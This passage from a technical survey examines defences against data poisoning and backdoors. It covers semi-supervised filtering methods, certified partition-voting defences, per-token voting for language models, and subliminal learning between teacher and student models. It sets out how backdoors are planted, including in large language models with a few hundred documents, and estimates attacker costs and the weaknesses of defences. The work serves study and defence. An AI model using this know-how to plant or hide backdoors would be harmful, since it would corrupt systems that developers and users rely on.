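The models' errors are unlikely to be independent, so agreement would probably help less than these figures suggest. Carlini trained 1,600 models on a shortened schedule, using different pairs of starting and target images. The attack succeeded in 51% of cases overall, but it almost always worked on some target images and almost never on others. Carlini could not explain the difference. If it comes from the images, two models will tend to fail on the same targets.

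A second model with a different view of the data would be a stronger check. If someone other than the attacker wrote a caption for every image in the pool, a gradual series of images would not form a gradual series of captions, so a model trained only on the captions would be unlikely to pass the label along. An attacker who also writes the captions could remove this protection.

Attackers can also plant backdoors through the unlabelled pool. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, added a trigger to unlabelled images and altered them to influence the pseudo-labels that FixMatch would assign. The most effective version had an average attack success rate of 96.9%. The attacker did not need to know the victim's network architecture, so simply adding a network with a different architecture may not provide much protection.

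### Networks learn triggers first

A 2021 defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the finding that a network's loss falls faster on triggered examples than on clean ones. It sets aside the examples with the smallest losses, up to a fixed share of the data, and trains the network to unlearn them. This is the reverse of small-loss selection, which treats such examples as clean.

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) tested DBD, an earlier defence that treats poison as label noise and uses small losses to pick out the clean half of the data. In five of their six attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, 10% of the images contained triggers, but triggered images made up between 19.2% and 19.9% of the half that DBD selected as clean. That half therefore contained nearly all the triggered images, at almost twice their original concentration.

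Their own method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a network to be as backdoored as possible and uses it to find the poison.

1. Train a network on all the data for 20 passes, and mark the half of the examples that it fits best as suspicious.
2. Train a new reference network on the suspicious examples, and make it unlearn the rest.
3. Mark every example as suspicious if the reference network gives its label a probability above 50%. Use the best-fitting half of these to train the reference network further, and repeat.
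4. Use the reference network from the first round to recover clean examples that the last one has marked by mistake.
5. Discard the examples that are still suspicious, and train the final network on the others.

Step 4 is necessary because the last reference network has learned to give the attacker's label so readily that it also fits ordinary images that really belong to that class. The first reference network retains some information about ordinary images and can distinguish many of them from the triggered ones.

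The six attacks in the main comparison include BadNets (a small patch), Blend (a faint second image over the whole image), WaNet (a slight warping of the image) and a clean-label attack. The table shows averages over all six. The CIFAR-10 averages are recalculated from the results for each attack, because the paper's printed averages do not match those results.

| Dataset | Measure | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | DBD | HARVEY |
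|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 93.8% | 88.6% | 91.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | 100.0% | 11.9% | 68.8% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst attack success rate | 100.0% | 55.8% | 100.0% | 1.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Accuracy | 57.0% | 47.2% | 51.3% | 57.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Attack success rate | 99.9% | 16.9% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Worst attack success rate | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.5% |

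HARVEY works because it finds almost all the poison, at least 98.5% in these tests. To catch that much, it also discards clean data. On CIFAR-10, about a third of the images it discarded were clean, but so many images were left that this hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy might suffer more for a rare class or a small dataset.

Without the unlearning in step 2, HARVEY's accuracy under WaNet fell from 93.6% to 80.9% and the attack success rate rose from 1.2% to 8.1%, because the reference network had learned too much about ordinary images to separate them from poisoned ones.

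### Self-training keeps the backdoor

A backdoored model gives triggered images the attacker's label, so training a new model on its labels should reproduce the backdoor. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* tested this on CIFAR-10. The researchers treated a fifth of the images as labelled, poisoned 10% of those, and trained a teacher that reached 81.5% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. They then discarded the original labels and used only the teacher's pseudo-labels.

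| Images the teacher labels | Triggers in the unlabelled images | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled only | None | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| Unlabelled only | 10% | 72.2% | 100.0% |
| Labelled and unlabelled | None | 81.3% | 100.0% |
| Labelled and unlabelled | 10% | 76.5% | 100.0% |

The backdoor disappeared only in the first case, where the student never saw a triggered image. A completely backdoored teacher can therefore train a clean student, but only if the developer has a pool without triggers. In the third row, the triggered images in the original labelled set were enough to bring the backdoor back, even though the student saw no others.

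To get round this, the researchers cropped each image to half its size and turned it upside down before the teacher labelled it, which often hid or damaged the trigger. When 1% of the unlabelled images contained a trigger, the attack success rate fell to 2.4% for a grey patch and 5.0% for a coloured one. At 10%, the rates were still 75.0% and 50.9%. For a clean-label attack, the rate was 44.9%. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, presumably because the changes also made the teacher mislabel more clean images.

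These experiments used one model at a time, but they suggest that a second model would help only if it had not learned the backdoor or could identify the images that contain it.

### A victim and a beneficiary

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave these two roles to separate networks. The Victim learns the backdoor and identifies suspicious images, while the Beneficiary is the network the developer will use.

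The Victim detects poison by the entropy of its predictions:

e = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that it gives to class k. Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it gives every class the same probability. After a little training, the Victim is very confident about triggered images but still unsure about most clean ones, so low entropy is a sign of poison.

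1. Train the Victim on all the data for one pass. After that, train it only on images with low-entropy predictions, so that it learns the trigger better and better.
2. Train the Beneficiary on the remaining images. Blend the part of each image that a network relies on most with the same part of another image, which tends to damage any trigger. Zhu and colleagues call this AttentionMix.
3. Discard the labels of the suspicious images, have the Beneficiary supply pseudo-labels for them, and subtract the Victim's predictions from those pseudo-labels. Train the Beneficiary on the result.

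The subtraction in step 3 reduces a label's weight in proportion to the probability the Victim gives that label. Suppose the Beneficiary has learned part of the backdoor and labels a triggered cat "aeroplane", the attacker's choice. If the Victim gives "aeroplane" a probability of 97%, the label keeps only 3% of its weight and has little effect on training. If the Beneficiary correctly labels an ordinary cat and the Victim gives "cat" only 10%, the label keeps 90% of its weight. Agreement with the Victim is therefore a reason to ignore a label, whereas in tri-training agreement between two models is a reason to use it.

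The complete method reduced the attack success rate to between 0.2% and 1.1% for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was about 94%, at most 1.1 percentage points lower than without a defence. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the attack success rate was between 0.03% and 1.9%.

Zhu and colleagues also added the components one at a time. The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10. The Dynamic attack gives every image a different trigger.

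| Components | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Filtering by the Victim | 10.0% | 76.7% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 2.7% |
| Filtering and AttentionMix | 0.4% | 1.4% | 25.2% | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| The above, with ordinary pseudo-labels | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 28.8% | 3.3% |
| The above, with subtraction for suspicious images | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
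| Complete method | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Filtering alone did little against Blend, WaNet and Dynamic, because the Victim missed some of the triggered images and those were enough to create a backdoor. AttentionMix then produced most of the improvement against Blend, and pseudo-labels produced most of the remaining improvement against WaNet. Ordinary pseudo-labels made the results slightly worse for BadNets and the clean-label attack, because the Beneficiary gave some triggered images the attacker's label again. Subtraction corrected this and helped most against Dynamic.

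The defence is weakest in the Victim's first few passes. Zhu and colleagues found that the Victim learns the trigger better when more of the data is poisoned, but they tested no share below 10%, only shares from 10% to 50%. HARVEY's main tests also mostly used 10%. Souly and colleagues backdoored a large language model with just 250 documents, which is much less poison. A trigger that appears in only a few examples might still create a backdoor without being the first thing a network learns.

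### A shallow model that absorbs the trigger

HARVEY and the Victim try to find poisoned examples, whereas Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE) keeps them all in the training data and tries to prevent the main model from learning from them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed it for text classifiers in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*. A trigger in text can be a rare word, a fixed sentence or a particular sentence structure.

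DPoE trains the main model together with a shallow one, which consists of only the first few layers of the same language model. A shallow model has difficulty with the real task but can learn a simple connection between a trigger and a label. During training, DPoE combines the two models' predictions:

p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

where p is the main model's prediction, b is the shallow model's, and β sets how much weight the shallow model gets. The formula multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 100%. After training, the developer uses only the main model.

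For example, take a film review with a trigger and the attacker's label "positive". Suppose β is 1 and the main model is undecided, at 50% for each label. If the shallow model has learned the trigger and gives "positive" 99%, the combined prediction is also 99%, which leaves an error of 1%. On a clean review where both models are undecided, the combined prediction is 50% and so is the error. Training adjusts the main model's prediction in proportion to this error, so the clean review has 50 times as much effect.

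The labels on triggered examples may still be wrong, so DPoE adds a method for dealing with label noise. Liu and colleagues applied R-Drop most widely, which trains the main model to give consistent answers when random parts of it are disabled. To let the developer choose settings such as β without any clean data, DPoE treats examples as probably poisoned if the shallow model is very confident about them and the main model is not, and as probably clean if the reverse is true.

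In the original tests, 5% to 20% of the training examples were poisoned. On film reviews, R-Drop kept the attack success rate between 6.1% and 23.0%, with accuracy between 88.9% and 91.5%. On classifying tweets as offensive or not, the attack success rate was between 5.0% and 7.6%. In all tests on the larger language model Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was below 20% and accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points.

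Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), two of whom helped design DPoE, found serious weaknesses in it. In their follow-up, *Two Heads are Better than One*, they reimplemented DPoE and added a harder trigger, in which the attacker rewrites a text in a particular style. They also tested a nested version with four shallow models instead of one, and a small network that sets the weight of each. The table shows the attack success rate on film reviews. Models trained on clean data also have a rate above zero, because they sometimes misclassify the altered reviews.

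| Trigger | No defence | Clean training data | DPoE, original test | DPoE, repeat test | Nested version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 99.8% | 8.3% | 6.1% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 10.9% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Sentence structure | 95.6% | 27.2% | 23.0% | 90.6% | 40.0% |
| Writing style | 86.4% | 17.4% | not tested | 85.1% | 61.3% |
| First three mixed | 94.8% | 17.5% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 26.0% |
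| All four mixed | 90.0% | 16.8% | not tested | 53.7% | 44.7% |

DPoE gave almost no protection against the style trigger. A shallow model probably cannot recognise a writing style well enough to absorb the trigger, so the main model learns it instead. For the sentence-structure trigger, the attack success rate was 23.0% in the original test and 90.6% in the repeat, although both used the same type of language model and the same share of poison. Graf and colleagues do not explain the difference. DPoE may depend heavily on settings that the developer must choose without clean data.

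The nested version did better, but not reliably. It normally begins by training each shallow model to recognise one kind of trigger, which requires a small clean dataset and a good guess about what the attacker will use. Omitting this step reduced the success rate of attacks that used sentence structure as the trigger from 40.0% to 12.9% on film reviews, but raised it from 4.2% to 99.8% on a task that sorts questions by type.

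### Two networks and a small clean set

*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) is closer to co-training because its two networks learn from each other. Like the nested version of DPoE, it needs some clean data, in the form of a small set of images that the developer trusts. Huo and Wolter noticed that a backdoored network often ranks the right answer second. Given an image of a dog that contains the trigger, it may put nearly all its probability on the attacker's label, "truck", but give "dog" more than any of the other classes. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the true class was among the network's top two predictions more than 80% of the time.

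1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the poisoned data in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, take the teacher's predicted probabilities, remove the class given by the image's label, and rescale the others to add up to 100%. Train a second network, the student, on these.
3. Train both networks on the trusted images. The student also learns to match the teacher's predictions, while the teacher learns to match the student's internal representations.

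The student begins with a weaker backdoor than the teacher but lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, step 2 reduced the average attack success rate only from 94.4% to 78.3%, so the student was still badly backdoored when the exchange began. After step 3, the rate was 3.3%.

Clean images can weaken a backdoor even without a second network, so the most informative comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on the same images, which made up 5% of the training set. The table shows averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a set of traffic-sign images) and five on CIFAR-100.

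| Dataset | Measure | No defence | Fine-tuning | NT-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | 94.4% | 13.2% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| GTSRB | Attack success rate | 77.8% | 30.5% | 3.8% |
| GTSRB | Accuracy | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attack success rate | 83.9% | 5.6% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 71.6% | 59.8% | 66.3% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the two networks together kept more accuracy than fine-tuning alone and did much better against the hardest attacks. Against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 54.4%, compared with 1.9% for NT-ML. The two networks had to learn from each other. When only the student learned, it became accurate but kept the backdoor. When only the teacher learned, it lost the backdoor but also some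 accuracy.

NT-ML's weakest result on CIFAR-10 was against Narcissus, a more recent clean-label attack, which still succeeded 9.0% of the time. On CIFAR-100, NT-ML lost 5.3 percentage points of accuracy. Removing a backdoor does not guarantee a correct answer. On average, NT-ML assigned 74.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to their true class, but only 43.7% when the trigger was a simulated reflection across the whole picture. Huo and Wolter leave attackers who know about the defence to future work. Such an attacker might try to make the network's second choice wrong too, since the student depends on that choice.

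### When a trigger looks like any other feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that none of these methods can work without assumptions about how the data should look, because a backdoor is otherwise indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

Suppose that 1% of the photographs in a dataset show a dog with a red collar, and no other animal in the dataset has one. It may be that only dog owners buy such collars, or an attacker may have added them to ordinary photographs of dogs, planning to put one on a cat later. If the photographs and labels are identical in both cases, any method that examines only the dataset must reach the same conclusion about both, so it will either miss the attack or raise a false alarm about a real pattern.

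Comparing models does not expose poison that they all learn, because models trained on the same dataset depend only on that dataset and on random choices unrelated to the attacker. Two networks, or even ten, may all learn to label anything with a red collar "dog". Their agreement is evidence that the pattern is easy to learn from the data, but not that it is genuine.

A defence therefore needs either outside information or an assumption about what poison is like. NT-ML gets outside information from its trusted images. CoG assumes that the attacker has difficulty changing both links and features, and Cronus assumes that most parties have sound data. HARVEY, the Victim and DPoE assume that networks learn the trigger more easily than the real task. Khaddaj and colleagues' own detection method makes a similar assumption and comes with a guarantee if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the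 data.

Such assumptions can fail even when they are reasonable. An attacker can choose a trigger that is harder to learn, as the style trigger was for DPoE's shallow model. A defence may also discard a genuine feature as poison because it is very easy to learn. Co-training strengthens the labels on which its models confidently agree, while the Victim and the Beneficiary weaken them. Either choice can be right, depending on where the pattern came from, and the developer cannot determine that by training more models on the same data.

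## Splitting the training data so that no attack reaches every model, 2020–2026

Models that train on the same data can all learn the same poison, so a developer may give each model different data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided the training set into separate parts and trained one model on each, so that a poisoned example affects only one model. This lets a developer prove that up to a certain number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction, regardless of what they contain or how well the attacker knows the defence.

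### One example, one vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) works as follows.

1. Calculate a number from each training example by a fixed rule, known as a hash function. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide that number by k, the number of parts, and use the remainder to assign the example to a part.
3. Train one model on each part, with fixed random settings so that the same data always produce the same model.
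4. Give a new input to all k models and take the answer with the most votes. If there is a tie, choose the class that comes first in a fixed list.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding a poisoned image doesn't move any other image to a different part. It changes the contents of one part, and therefore one model and at most one vote. The worst outcome is that this vote moves from the winning class to its closest rival, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of g votes therefore withstands about g/2 added or deleted examples. The exact number is

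ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where n₁ is the winner's votes, n₂ is the rival's, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if not. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 31 of 50 models label an image "cat", 15 label it "dog" and four choose other classes. Seven poisoned examples can switch seven votes from "cat" to "dog", but "cat" still wins by 24 to 22. An eighth can tie the vote at 23 each, and the order of the classes in the list then decides the result. Altering an existing image counts as two changes because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part of the training data.

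This proof holds even if the models' errors aren't independent. If many models make the same natural mistake, the correct answer has a smaller lead or loses, but each poisoned example still changes at most one vote. The developer doesn't need clean data either. If the lead on the suspect data is large enough to withstand all the poisoned examples in it, the clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer may be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the models without poisoned training data.

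### What the guarantee costs

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The table's last column gives the number of added or deleted training examples at which half of the test images are still certain to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
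| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Even a unanimous vote of k models can withstand no more than k/2 changes, so a strong guarantee needs many parts, which leaves each model with less data. Using many parts works well for handwritten digits, where 3,000 models that are each right about half the time are right 93% of the time when they vote. On CIFAR-10, however, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee, and the best guarantee covers only nine examples in 50,000. The undefended networks in HARVEY's tests were about 94% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the guarantee may lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the networks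 were of different types.

Overlapping training sets would make the individual models more accurate, but they would also let one poisoned example reach several models. If each model trained on half of the data, as one standard recommendation for accuracy suggests, a poisoned example would reach about half of the models. Tri-training has the same problem because its bootstrap samples overlap.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) showed how to use overlap without weakening the guarantee. The method divides the data into kd small parts and gives each part to d of kd models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, and each poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the models. The guarantee improves because it takes into account how those models already vote. With k = 50 and d = 32, a poisoned example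 reaches 32 of 1,600 models. If 24 of them vote "cat" and eight already vote "dog", the attacker can switch only the 24, which reduces the lead of "cat" over "dog" by 48 votes, compared with 64 if all 32 had voted "cat".

With these settings on CIFAR-10, the share of test images certain to stay correct after ten changes to the training data rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. On GTSRB, the largest gain was from 30.2% to 35.0%, for 15 changes and 100 parts. The vote's accuracy barely changed, but the developer had to train 32 times as many models.

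All these figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose different poison for every test image. A real attacker has to use the same poison for all of them, so the true damage may be smaller. Wang, Levine and Feizi calculated the guarantee both ways for ordinary DPA, with a single change to the CIFAR-10 training data. When they considered each test image separately, 67.9% were certain to stay correct, but no single change could reduce overall accuracy below 68.8%.

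### When the models start teaching one another

If the 50 models co-train, each labels images from a common pool for the others. A poisoned image in the first model's part of the training data changes that model, which may then give the pool different pseudo-labels. The other 49 models train on those pseudo-labels and so depend indirectly on the poisoned image. The proof therefore no longer guarantees that the image can change at most one vote.

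Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, give a more general theorem that shows how much is lost. If each change to the data can affect up to h parts, the vote withstands r changes as long as

h × r ≤ ρ

For separate models, h is 1, which gives the original guarantee. If all 50 models teach one another, h is 50. But ρ is at most 25, even when the vote is unanimous, so the condition fails for a single poisoned example.

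A more limited exchange would keep part of the guarantee. If 51 models taught one another only in groups of three, h would be 3 and a unanimous vote would withstand eight changes instead of 25. Seventeen models that never exchanged anything would also withstand eight, so each group would add no more to the guarantee than a single model.

An attack can still fail without the guarantee. Under tri-training's agreement rule, one poisoned model can pass on a wrong label only if another model makes the same mistake. But it can also block correct labels by disagreeing with them, and nobody can predict in general how a neural network will respond to a slightly different training set, so the proof has to allow for the worst response.

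The developer could pass on only the pseudo-labels whose lead is too large for the expected number of poisoned examples to overturn. The attacker could not change these labels, but could still push other images above or below the required lead. That would change which images the models train on, so the guarantee would still not carry over to the models.

The same difficulty affects Cronus, whose parties hold separate data but train on shared predictions in every round. It also affects a student that learns from several teachers, as in *Defense via Consensus* (2026), because the student depends on all the data its teachers used.

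### Sharing the images but not the labels

Models can safely share information that the attacker can't alter. Levine and Feizi's second method, SS-DPA, assumes that the attacker can change labels but not images, so all the models can learn from every image as long as each label goes to only one model.

1. Sort the images by their pixel values and deal them out to the k parts in turn. Changing a label doesn't affect the order.
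2. Train one network on all the images without their labels, so that it learns a useful numerical description of each image.
3. For each part, train a simple classifier on these descriptions and the labels in that part.
4. Take a majority vote.

The difference is largest on CIFAR-10. With the data split into 1,000 parts, each model has only 50 labels, but the models' average accuracy is 75.8%, compared with 23.2% in DPA. The models' vote is 89.0% accurate, and half of the test images are certain to stay correctly classified after 392 label changes.

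In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi used only the handwritten digits 1 and 7. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using any labels. They then used the 13,007 labels only as votes on which cluster contained which digit. The resulting classifier was 95.5% accurate and could withstand 5,952 wrong labels, or 45.8% of the total.

SS-DPA gives no guarantee against an attacker who can add or alter images, because the attacker could influence the descriptions that all the models use. Adding even a harmless image would also shift every later image in the sorted list by one place, into a different part. The guarantee therefore does not cover clean-label attacks or most image backdoors.

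Pseudo-labels can also be safe if they stay within one part. Gosch and colleagues used them to protect graphs such as citation networks, which have too few labels to divide. When they split the labels of the citation network Cora-ML into 281 parts, each part had about four labels, fewer than the network's seven classes. With 80 parts, the vote was about 40% accurate, while a single model trained on all the labels reached 78.8%.

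Their method, ST-GPA, adds more labels separately within each part. It first spreads the known labels to linked documents, which they call co-training, and then a graph network adds the labels it is most confident about. A wrong label can cause errors in both steps, but only within its own part, so it can still change at most one vote. ST-GPA can also divide the links among the parts and predict some of the missing links in each. Gosch and colleagues report much stronger guarantees than with plain splitting, and competitive accuracy. The guarantees cover changed labels and links but not changed document features, which all the parts share.

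### Two hundred and fifty documents, three models

The DPA proof assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. Real attacks usually need more. Souly and colleagues, for example, used 250 documents to backdoor each of their language models. If a developer trains three such models on the same text, the same 250 documents can change all three votes.

If the developer splits the text into three parts, the attacker needs about 500 poisoned documents to control two of the three votes, assuming each model still takes 250. An attacker who knows the hash function can change a few words in a document until it falls in the right part. Without knowing the function, the attacker would need about 750 documents, because they would scatter over all three parts, with roughly 250 in each. With 51 parts, a majority would take 26 × 250 = 6,500 documents, but each model would be trained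 on only 2% of the text.

By the earlier estimate for web comments, an attacker would have to try about 380,000 pages instead of 190,000 to place 500 documents. Splitting the text three ways therefore doubles the attacker's work, which may not be much of an obstacle for automated software. The formal guarantee is much weaker still, because it covers only one changed document even when all three models agree.

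Giving each model less clean text may also reduce the number of poisoned examples needed per model, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is small. They trained models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the standard amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. But they did not test very small parts, such as 2% of the usual text.

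### Votes on every word

Unlike classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers, language models write long texts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the separately trained models vote on each token before generating the next.

Some guarantees cover any change to a token, while others cover only a change to a particular harmful token. Suppose 20 models vote on a token, and the leading choice gets 12 votes, a harmless alternative six and a harmful token two. An attacker can bring the harmless alternative level with the leader by changing three votes, but has to change five to bring the harmful token level. Guarantees against specific harmful outputs can therefore be stronger than guarantees against any change.

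In their largest experiment, they trained a model with about a billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. Voting among the copies produced the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to produce a different valid tool call, close to the maximum of 250. Running the 500 copies one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Changing only the last three layers of each copy made the system about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the minimum number of examples an attacker would have to change in the median case fell to 163.

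Ghitu and Wicker also tested real backdoor attacks on 20 models, each trained on a separate part of a human preference dataset. The attacker poisoned 10% of the dataset, far more than the guarantee could cover. The vote still reduced the attack success rate in every test, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. Each part presumably contained about the same share of poison as the whole dataset but only a twentieth as many poisoned examples. The result therefore fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the voting may also have helped.

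These guarantees apply only to the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies in the tool experiment started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could be in every copy. Protecting the pretraining data in the same way would require pretraining a separate model on each part of the text.

### How much poison any defence can tolerate

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poison DPA or any better method could tolerate. If the best possible learning method needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, then no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. The conjecture gives this limit only up to a constant factor, and it assumes that the attacker knows what clean data look like and can both add and remove examples.

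If a learner needs at least n examples to understand the task, and N/n of the N examples in the dataset are poisoned, a random selection of n will contain one poisoned example on average. In a dataset of 50,000, a method that needs 200 examples could therefore tolerate on the order of 250 poisoned ones, and a method that needs only 50 could tolerate on the order of 1,000.

Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for three simple kinds of task. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to find each group's label. In the hardest, every input has an unrelated label that the learner must memorise. In the third, each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. The conjecture has not been proved for neural networks on real data.

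If the conjecture is true, DPA is already close to the best possible defence. Splitting N training examples into parts of n gives N/n models, and their vote can withstand a number of changes proportional to N/n. Further progress would have to come from models that learn from less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training DPA's models on more varied alterations of each image. At similar accuracy, the number of changes DPA could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. Pseudo-labels within each part may help for the same reason.

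The conjecture also suggests why more clean text did not protect Souly and colleagues' models. If n stays the same, the tolerable amount of poison should grow with N, but only for a defence that uses the extra data. Each of their models trained on all its text without dividing it. A developer with a larger collection could divide it into more parts and train a voting model on each. But a language model may need a very large n, which would leave room for only a few parts.

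The limit concerns attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the limit may overstate the danger from attacks on overall accuracy, because poison that changes one prediction may not change another.

### Are many parts necessary?

DPA needs many parts because its proof assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to make each model give each possible wrong answer. They then use these counts to find the fewest label changes that would change the overall vote. If three models agree and each takes 50 changed labels to flip, the attacker needs 100 to win a majority, whereas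 the standard proof cannot rule out an attack with two.

With this method, ten parts gave a better guarantee on CIFAR-10 than 1,000. The median correctly classified image withstood 219 changed labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These models used strong regularisation, which limits how much a few examples can influence them. With weak regularisation, increasing the number of parts improved the guarantee at first.

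Mohgaonkar and colleagues also calculated guarantees for a single model trained on all the data. On several datasets, the single model did better than a vote among models of the same type. On CIFAR-10, it was certain to classify some images correctly after 1,000 label changes, while SS-DPA with 1,000 parts can never guarantee a correct answer after more than 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore ask whether splitting the data makes a robust model less robust. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gets exact guarantees in a different way, by computing the most damaging attack that a given threat model allows.

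Their main calculations treat neural networks as infinitely wide, which makes training simple enough to analyse but only approximates real networks. As in SS-DPA, they also assume that the attacker can change labels but not images.

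## Consensus among several teacher models, 2025–2026

A vote among separately trained models limits the damage from a poisoned example, but the developer has to run every model for each answer. Training one student model on answers from several teachers takes less compute. However, the student can learn things from a teacher's answers that a person reading them would not notice.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

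Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
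4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
5. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

When the teacher had a preference for wolves and the student kept its standard instructions, the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. It reached 97.9% when the researchers told the student, in both training and testing, that it was ChatGPT. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors can pass between models in the same way.

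In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activations. Telling the teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector makes the teacher favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to reproduce those picks learns a similar vector, so it also comes to favour cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector while the teacher generated the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

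This explains why subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student were fine-tuned from the same base model. Another model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't move it toward its own cat vector. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Adding a model's own vector usually helped it predict text it had generated with the same preference, but adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

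Whenever one model's outputs train another, a poisoned model could pass on an unwanted trait even if all its answers are correct. The risk is greater if the models are copies of the same base, and probably smaller if the outputs are single class labels, which carry much less information than long texts.

The effect is also fragile. It depends on LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard instructions that the student saw during training. When they removed these instructions before asking about animals, the 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9%. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't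 disclose its training method.

### Why content filters miss it

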